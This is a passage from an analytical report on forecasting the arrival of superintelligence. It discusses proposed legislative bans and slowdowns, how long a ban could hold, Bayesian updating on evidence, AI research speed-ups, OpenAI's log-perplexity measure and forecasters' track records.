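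The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, companies would have to suspend work on advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety requirements. Superintelligence would be permanently illegal. Courts could break up companies that broke the law and imprison their executives for decades. Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that exceeds a human brain at most functions or could threaten humanity. That threshold is lower than the one used in this report, so the bill would stop development earlier.

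Some people inside AI companies also support some kind of restraint. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, and called for the industry to change course. In response, Representative Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

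Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the outline for legislation that he published on 30 November. The outline includes safety tests that could lead the government to block a model, outside evaluators inside the companies, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. But he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

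A waiting period of this length would hardly move the outer limit. If superintelligence were five generations of models away and each had to wait the full 60 to 90 days, the rule would add 10 to 15 months. With twenty generations, it would add three to five years. The delay would be shorter if companies used the time for work they had to do anyway. The extra time could matter greatly to people trying to make the systems safe, but it would make little difference to a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in 2050.

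### How long a ban could hold

If governments can enforce a permanent ban, there is no latest date by which superintelligence must arrive. Today they could focus on a few companies, because training a leading model takes an enormous number of chips. Enforcement becomes harder as computation gets cheaper.

Suppose that the training run that would produce superintelligence costs a billion dollars today, and that a ban becomes very hard to enforce once it costs a million. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. The thousandfold fall in cost would then take this long:

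| What keeps improving | Years until the run costs $1 million |
|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 5 |
| Algorithms only | 6 |
| Chips only | 25 |

If a ban stopped companies from training large models but let researchers keep improving algorithms, small groups might be able to break it within a few years. A ban that also ended most research on algorithms might last for decades. Governments could gain more time by restricting the production of advanced chips, which depends on equipment from a handful of companies. They would then have to persuade every industry that uses such chips to accept slower progress.

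The billion-dollar figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows what the decisive run would cost. If existing data centres are powerful enough, inspectors would need to control the chips inside them from the first day. If superintelligence needed anything like the computation that evolution used, small groups couldn't afford it even if prices fell a millionfold.

How long a ban lasted would depend on more than its cost. Supporters can point to human cloning, which most scientists avoid because they think it is wrong, even though there aren't inspectors in every laboratory. After several decades, investors might lose interest in superintelligence and few researchers might want to build it. Opponents can answer that cloning offers no comparable military or commercial prize. Developers might work just below the legal limit while chips accumulated for other uses, and progress could then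 be much faster after the ban than before it. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is a good argument against one country acting alone, but a weaker one against a treaty if each side can check what the other is doing.

We can at least see how sensitive the date is to these arguments. If a ban has the same chance of failing every year, its expected life depends on that chance as follows:

| Chance of failing each year | Time until an even chance of failure | Chance of lasting a century |
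|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 years | 0.6% |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% |

There is no good record to use in choosing a row. The yearly risk would probably also change, rising as computation got cheaper or falling as people became used to the ban. If the risk fell quickly enough, the ban might never end, and even a forecaster certain that superintelligence is possible could not give a latest date for it.

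### Collapse and extinction

Bostrom wrote that the only thing likely to prevent superintelligence altogether is a catastrophe that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. His claim assumes that science and technology otherwise keep advancing, but a lesser disaster could interrupt that progress.

A war or pandemic that destroyed chip factories and power grids would halt every route at once. Emulation needs advanced microscopes and computers, and embryo selection needs cheap gene sequencing, so neither would be much use as a backup. Population decline could cause the same problem more slowly. The first time people built industry, about 6,800 years passed between the start of Hanson's farming era and the first electronic computers. Survivors with books and working machines should rebuild faster, but how much faster depends on what survived, and none of the growth trends described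 earlier includes a recovery of this kind.

Extinction affects a forecast differently, because it turns some of the late dates into "never". If superintelligence has a constant chance a of arriving each year, and extinction from other causes has a constant chance c, then

chance that superintelligence comes first ≈ a / (a + c)

If a is 1 in 370, Davidson's rate for general AI after seventy years of failure, and we suppose that c is 1 in 1,000, the chance that superintelligence ever arrives is 73%. A forecaster who accepted those numbers could still give a median date, about 310 years away, but could not give a date by which the chance of arrival would reach 80%.

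## Which evidence would narrow the range

New evidence could make some dates for superintelligence much less plausible, though nobody can name a latest date. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, doubts that evidence will settle the timing before it arrives. In March 2026 he argued for "broad timelines", meaning that people should spread their probability over many years instead of choosing an early or late forecast. His own median was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He was forecasting transformative AI, which is probably a lower threshold than superintelligence. He loosely defined transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that was doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

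Ord's main reason is that well-informed people give dates decades apart. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that the people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. He also points out that individual forecasters have wide ranges, which readers miss when they see only a median. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

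The intervals for superintelligence may have been even wider. A commenter on Ord's essay put them at 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Lifland. If those figures are right, two forecasters known for early dates each gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would take roughly 140 years or more to arrive.

Ord's argument is a good one for readers who can't judge the evidence themselves, but it is weaker for a forecaster who knows of a measurement that others haven't yet taken into account.

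### What one measurement changed

Forecasts can move quickly. Mowshowitz reports that many people shortened their timelines after METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly because he already believed the companies' claims that AI was speeding up their research. He thinks anyone who made a large change must have been mistaken before. That is too harsh, since a forecaster who gives ten events a 10% chance each should expect about one to happen.

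Forecasts also move for reasons other than new evidence. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, its median forecast for automated coding moved three to five years later. Better modelling caused more of that change than new data did, and the main correction was to lower the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Within three months, the project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. METR then measured a speed-up that was very unlikely under the model, and the dates moved earlier again. Changing estimates of how much AI speeds up research before full automation have therefore caused large revisions in both directions, so this speed-up is one of the most useful things to measure well.

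A forecast can shift earlier or later without its range narrowing. In January 2026, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* repeated that the AI Futures Project's forecasters could not confidently predict a specific year. Their November forecasts still leave a 35–65% chance that AI won't outperform top experts before 2028.

### How evidence separates the forecasts

An observation helps us choose between forecasts only if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. Almost every forecaster expects AI to do better on coding tests next year, so higher scores will reveal very little about whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty. The rule for updating, known as Bayes' theorem, is

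new probability of a view = (old probability × chance that view gave to what happened) / (sum of the same products for all views)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives a 30% probability to superintelligence arriving within years, 45% to it taking decades and 25% to it taking centuries. They consider two possible observations. One is that no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2028, although nobody has deliberately slowed development. The other is reliable evidence in 2027 that AI has sped up progress at a leading company to four times its historical rate.

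| | Years | Decades | Centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Chance each view gives to no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Probability after that observation | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| Chance each view gives to a fourfold speed-up in 2027 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability after that observation | 76% | 23% | 1% |

Seeing the fourfold speed-up would have a large effect because it is five times as likely under the case for years as under the case for decades, and fifty times as likely as under the case for centuries. But this person should give it only about a 20% chance of happening. If 2027 passes without it, the probability of the case for years drops from 30% to 19%, a much smaller change. Averaged over both outcomes, learning whether a superhuman researcher arrives by the end of 2028 would change the probability of the case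 for years by 26 percentage points, compared with 18 for the speed-up, though the speed-up result would be known a year sooner.

The result depends heavily on the chances in the table. Someone who thinks that a shortage of slow data will delay superintelligence by decades might not find very fast AI research surprising. If the fourfold speed-up had a chance of 0.3 instead of 0.1 under the decades view, observing it would leave a probability of 52% on years and 47% on decades. Forecasters therefore need to write down these chances before the evidence arrives, because otherwise each side can decide afterwards that it had expected the evidence.

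The condition about a deliberate slowdown also matters. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent a superhuman researcher by the end of 2028, and outsiders can't tell whether it happened. If no such researcher exists by then, the probability of the case for years would fall only to 20%, not 11%. Companies that slow down without saying when and by how much therefore make the forecasts harder to test.

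If a second company reported a fourfold speed-up from independent data, applying the rule again would raise the probability of the "years" case from 76% to 94%. Another article about the first company's figures should hardly change that probability, because we have already counted that evidence.

### Eight kinds of evidence

Judged by how far they would move the dates, how soon they could arrive and who could gather them, eight kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows:

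| Evidence | What it would mainly help to settle | Earliest useful results | Who could gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unredacted research data | Whether progress is still accelerating | Weeks to months | AI companies, auditors, legislatures |
| Experiments that vary labour and computing power separately | How far AI could speed up research on a fixed stock of chips | About a year | AI companies |
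| Tests in fields with slow feedback | Whether superintelligence would soon follow automated AI research | One to several years | Employers, independent testers |
| Progress when computing power grows more slowly | Whether the current pace can last | 2027 to the early 2030s | Anyone with public test results |
| Forecasters' track records | Which forecasts deserve more weight | A little every year | Forecasting groups |
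| Better historical data | How often ambitious research succeeds | Several years | Historians, economists |
| Artificial evolution experiments | How much computation a blind search needs | Several years | Universities, AI companies |
| Signs of life on other planets | How lucky evolution was on Earth | Unknown | Astronomers |

The first four kinds of evidence could change whether we expect superintelligence within years or decades. The rest would mostly improve estimates that are too imprecise to settle that question.

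### Data that companies already hold

The first evidence to seek is unredacted data, because it already exists. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages and was free to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing. The missing material can change how readers interpret a statement. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up below twofold, but Brinsa reports that the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

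OpenAI has shown that a company can publish some of this. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave an internal measure of how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word or part of a word that actually came next. Lower is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, each score corresponds to a typical probability for the right answer:

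| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% |

The scores come from OpenAI's code, which the models had not seen in training. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that companies should use the measure to set common limits on development. He thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of improvements to this stage of training as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. Forecasters could test that claim if OpenAI kept publishing the scores along with the computing power used for each model. A sharp fall in the scores without a matching rise in computing power would suggest better methods.

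Log-perplexity has serious gaps as a guide to when superintelligence could arrive. OpenAI acknowledges that it leaves out later training and the step-by-step reasoning that has made models much more capable. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The measure therefore didn't reflect most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025. Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

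Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Nobody foresaw which abilities would appear at which score, either. OpenAI doesn't name the abilities it expects between 0.68 and 0.70, so almost any impressive result would fit. A better test would list specific abilities in advance, including some that people with long timelines don't expect.

Comparisons between companies are difficult too, because each divides text into pieces in its own way and tests on different material. Microsoft avoided both problems by using OpenAI's test set and method of dividing text. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

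Anthropic may publish next, with the analysis Sam McCandlish promised. Mowshowitz wants the analysis to include scores like OpenAI's, but explains that Anthropic has just sold shares to the public, so it is in a legal "quiet period" until 14 December and could face lawsuits over any new figure. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Giving legislators private access would be a reasonable compromise, because it would let them check the figures with less risk of helping competitors, which McCandlish fears. Other forecasters would still have to trust someone else's reading.

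Company forecasts might be more useful than more raw data, which wouldn't end the argument because people can disagree about what it means. Kwa and some of his METR colleagues, for example, disagreed about what Anthropic's code output meant. METR saw Anthropic's predictions of how a future model would score. Auditors could later publish how accurate such predictions were without revealing how the company made them.

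AI companies' revenue is already partly public. Todd proposes watching Anthropic's revenue growth once the company earns most of the leading companies' revenue. If that growth stays at about tenfold a year, industry-wide revenue growth will have sped up. If it slows to OpenAI's pace, most of the apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share. The AI Futures Project calculated in December 2025 that revenue of $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. At tenfold growth, it would do so about two years earlier. No one knows what level of revenue would indicate superintelligence, so revenue is better evidence of the rate of progress than of how much progress remains.

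### Separating labour from computing power

Companies have increased their computing power, staff and use of AI at the same time, so we can't tell from their overall progress how much each contributed. METR guessed that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI attributes its steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Both could be right, since they describe different companies, but neither has isolated the cause.

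The difference matters a great deal for what happens when AI does all the research. Suppose that, on a fixed stock of chips,

pace of progress ∝ (research labour)^a

If a is 1, doubling the labour doubles the pace, and if a is close to zero, extra labour hardly helps. Suppose too that extra labour from AI has doubled a company's pace and nothing else has contributed. The value of a then depends on how much labour AI really added:

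| Labour multiplied by | Implied a | Pace if labour grew 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.28 | 7 times the old pace |
| 4 | 0.5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 times |

The first row uses the productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October. It is close to Forethought's assumption of 0.3 for a. The last row uses the top of the range for the value of people's work in METR's May survey. If AI really did double the pace, then the less it had helped each researcher, the faster progress could become with full automation. To argue for a slow future, a sceptic who thinks staff exaggerate their gains would also have to show that something other than AI caused the doubling, or that extra labour will become less useful as it grows. The second is quite likely, since a thousandfold increase in labour would leave each AI researcher with far fewer chips for experiments.

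A company could directly measure a, the exponent that relates research labour to the pace of progress. It might randomly assign similar research teams to four groups. One would work as usual, one would get twice as much AI labour, one would get twice as many chips, and one would get both. After about six months, independent reviewers would compare their progress. Under Forethought's assumption, doubling the labour should raise the pace by 23%. If a were 0.1, the pace would rise by only 7%, so the experiment would need enough teams to detect a small difference. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries to themselves for a while, which a company racing its rivals might not accept.

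A smaller version of the experiment could give AI agents short research problems and vary the limits on their thinking time and on the chips they can use for experiments. Researchers could repeat it hundreds of times in weeks. But the short problems might not resemble the work that leads to new training methods, and the effect of doubling labour would still be a weak basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold increase.

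Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain in labour productivity as one where the company would be equally happy to lose all AI help and instead have its technical staff do four hours of every kind of work in each hour. Its author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level, but said that confirmation would radically shorten his timelines. A fourfold gain in labour is much less than the fourfold speed-up of progress in the Bayesian example. With *a* = 0.3 and no extra chips, it would raise the pace of progress only about 1.5-fold, and a fourfold pace would require about a hundred times as much labour.

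### Tests where results come slowly

Even very fast AI research might leave gaps in fields where good data takes years to collect. Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate who has never had a job. It might learn faster than anyone, but it would lack the experience needed to run a large company. He estimates that it would need six months to 20 years to reach a senior level, depending on the occupation. He also argues that trial and error is impractical for many skills, since an AI that learned to run a café the way models learn mathematics might have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

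Employers could test how serious this problem is by giving AI systems and new human recruits the same unfamiliar job, with the same records to read, and comparing how much each improves in a year. People who think slow data could delay superintelligence by decades would expect the AI to start well and then improve slowly until its developers train a new model. Their view would become much harder to believe if each generation of AI needed fewer months than the last to catch up with experienced people.

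The longest tests can't give quick results, so testers could use history instead. For example, they could train a model only on material from before 2015 and ask it to predict how decisions made that year turned out. They would need to keep later information out of the training data, and they couldn't check predictions about options that people considered but never tried.

Success in a few occupations would also be weaker evidence than it appears. As Ord points out, AI has mastered one benchmark after another, but no one knows whether it still lacks one kind of ability or ten. The most informative tests would therefore use fields that developers haven't prepared for, chosen by people who expect AI to fail.

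### When computing power grows more slowly

A slowdown in the growth of computing power would be a natural experiment, since AI progress would either slow too or continue for other reasons. The first such test may come in 2027, because *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast growth of AI's time horizon would slow by then. The paper's reasoning was that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Raising that share from 1% to 50% would multiply it by fifty, but after that it could at most double.

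If progress is still fast at the end of 2027, this explanation of the recent speed-up will look much weaker. A slowdown would count against the earliest dates, but less strongly, because the AI Futures Project and others would want to know whether companies had slowed down on purpose.

A larger test may come from about 2032, when the supply of chips may start to grow much more slowly. If AI kept improving at its previous pace for several years after that, better algorithms would have to be compensating for the slower growth in chips. That would undermine the argument that most algorithmic progress depends on growing computing power. If progress slowed in proportion to the chips, we would have good reason to expect superintelligence to be decades away. Companies could make the result harder to interpret by moving chips from serving customers to research, so observers would need to know how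 many chips went to each.

### Evolution, other planets and history

Experiments with artificial evolution could improve the estimate of how much computation a blind search needs. Researchers would let simple simulated animals mutate and compete until they evolved a skill, then compare the computation this took with the computation needed to train a network in the same skill by ordinary methods. If evolution took a million times as much, for instance, this would suggest that the evolution anchor greatly overstates how much computation developers need.

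A simulation of evolution that used as much computation as a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run would match only about 50 seconds of natural evolution, at Cotra's estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP per second for all the world's nervous systems. Failure to evolve anything clever would therefore prove very little. Success would be more informative, but mainly about early steps such as learning to find food, which are not the steps most likely to have needed extraordinary luck.

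Life elsewhere would be valuable evidence because it is free of the observation selection effect. Astronomers seem most likely to find simple life, but that would be evidence about hard steps that AI developers don't have to repeat. Another civilisation would be far more informative. If astronomers thoroughly searched 10,000 Earth-like planets and found one civilisation, intelligence would probably not be much rarer than one case in 10,000 such planets. Correcting the evolution anchor for that much luck would add four orders of magnitude to its estimate of the computation needed. That is about 6 years of growth if computing power increases fivefold a year, or 33 years at the slowest rate considered earlier. Finding no civilisations would be consistent with both moderate and extreme rarity.

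Better historical data could arrive sooner. Davidson estimates a 0.3% to 7.8% chance that general AI arrives within the next ten years, depending on how he interprets past research efforts. Suppose historians tracked a hundred fields from their beginnings, including abandoned ones, and narrowed the chance of success in a field's first year to between 1 in 175 and 1 in 525. The ten-year chance would then be between 1.7% and 3.9%. This would improve the starting estimate, but the case for arrival within years rests on what AI has done recently, which those figures ignore.

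More reliable estimates of economic output before 1500 might show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps, but we still couldn't use them to predict when AI would cause the next acceleration.

### Forecasters' track records

Forecasters have been predicting human-level AI for decades, but most of the dates that matter haven't arrived. The AI Futures Project reviewed the main methods in December 2025 and thought that estimates based on the brain's computing power had done surprisingly well:

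| Forecaster or model | When made | Predicted date for general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil | About 2000 | Late 2020s |
| Shane Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 |

Moravec's first date was wrong, and nobody can yet judge the others. They look good mainly because many people now expect general AI at about the same time. That agreement would be stronger evidence if the newer forecasts didn't also rely on trends in computing power. The project has better support for its claim that these forecasters did better than most of their contemporaries probably would have.

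The inputs to a forecast are easier to check than its final date. Davidson's full model of AI progress originally gave 2040 for general AI. Both computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Checking the inputs showed which assumptions to correct. It didn't test the model's estimate of how much computation general AI needs, which could still be wrong.

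Grading intermediate predictions also helps. The AI Futures Project has repeatedly compared events with the AI 2027 scenario, and by August 2026 it estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Few forecasters with long timelines have published anything detailed enough to grade this way. Until they do, errors in early forecasts will be easier to see than equally large errors in late ones.

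We also need to compare forecasts with events rather than with later forecasts. In April 2025 Lifland distrusted his group's model, which predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, and chose 2030 instead. By December 2025 he thought his caution had been justified, because the new model predicted 2032. After the revisions of November 2026, the original model's date looks better than his. No superhuman coder had arrived by either point, so neither comparison showed which forecast was right.

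The project's best guess is that extending measured trends has worked better than intuition alone. *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo's early and detailed account of how AI might develop, is a partial exception. He wrote it almost entirely from intuition and believes it has held up well. But this is one success, and he became well known partly because of it, so it can't show how reliable intuition is in general.

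The outcome of a single disagreement will rarely show who forecasts better. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at just over 50%, while Erdil puts it at about 20%. If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo by about 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, it will favour Erdil by 1.6 to 1. Erdil would need results like that on five independent questions to build a combined advantage of ten to one, and most questions about AI progress in the same few years are not independent.

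### Why the late end narrows mostly by waiting

The evidence that could arrive soonest bears mainly on the next ten years or so. Most of what we should expect in that time is the same whether superintelligence is decades or centuries away, including that there will probably be no superhuman AI researcher in 2028. In the illustrative example, observing that there was none raised the probability of the centuries case only from 25% to 36%.

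The cases for decades and for centuries imply very different outcomes by 2050. Suppose that, without a deliberate slowdown, the chance of still having no superhuman researcher then is 2% if the case for years is right, 40% if the case for decades is right and 95% if the case for centuries is right. If there was still none, the probability of the case for centuries would rise from 25% to 56%. If one had arrived, it would fall to 2%. No experiment now available could separate the cases for decades and centuries so clearly, because an experiment may fail today for reasons that take either twenty years or two hundred to overcome.

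Waiting can push the latest plausible date further away. In Davidson's version of Laplace's rule with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the late end of the 80% interval is now about 3,320 years away. After ten more years without success, it would be about 3,410 years away, because each year of failure makes it slightly more likely that the problem is very hard. Only success, or a development that brings it clearly within reach, can quickly rule out most of the late dates. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would rule them out much sooner than any study of history or evolution, provided governments allowed it to continue its work.
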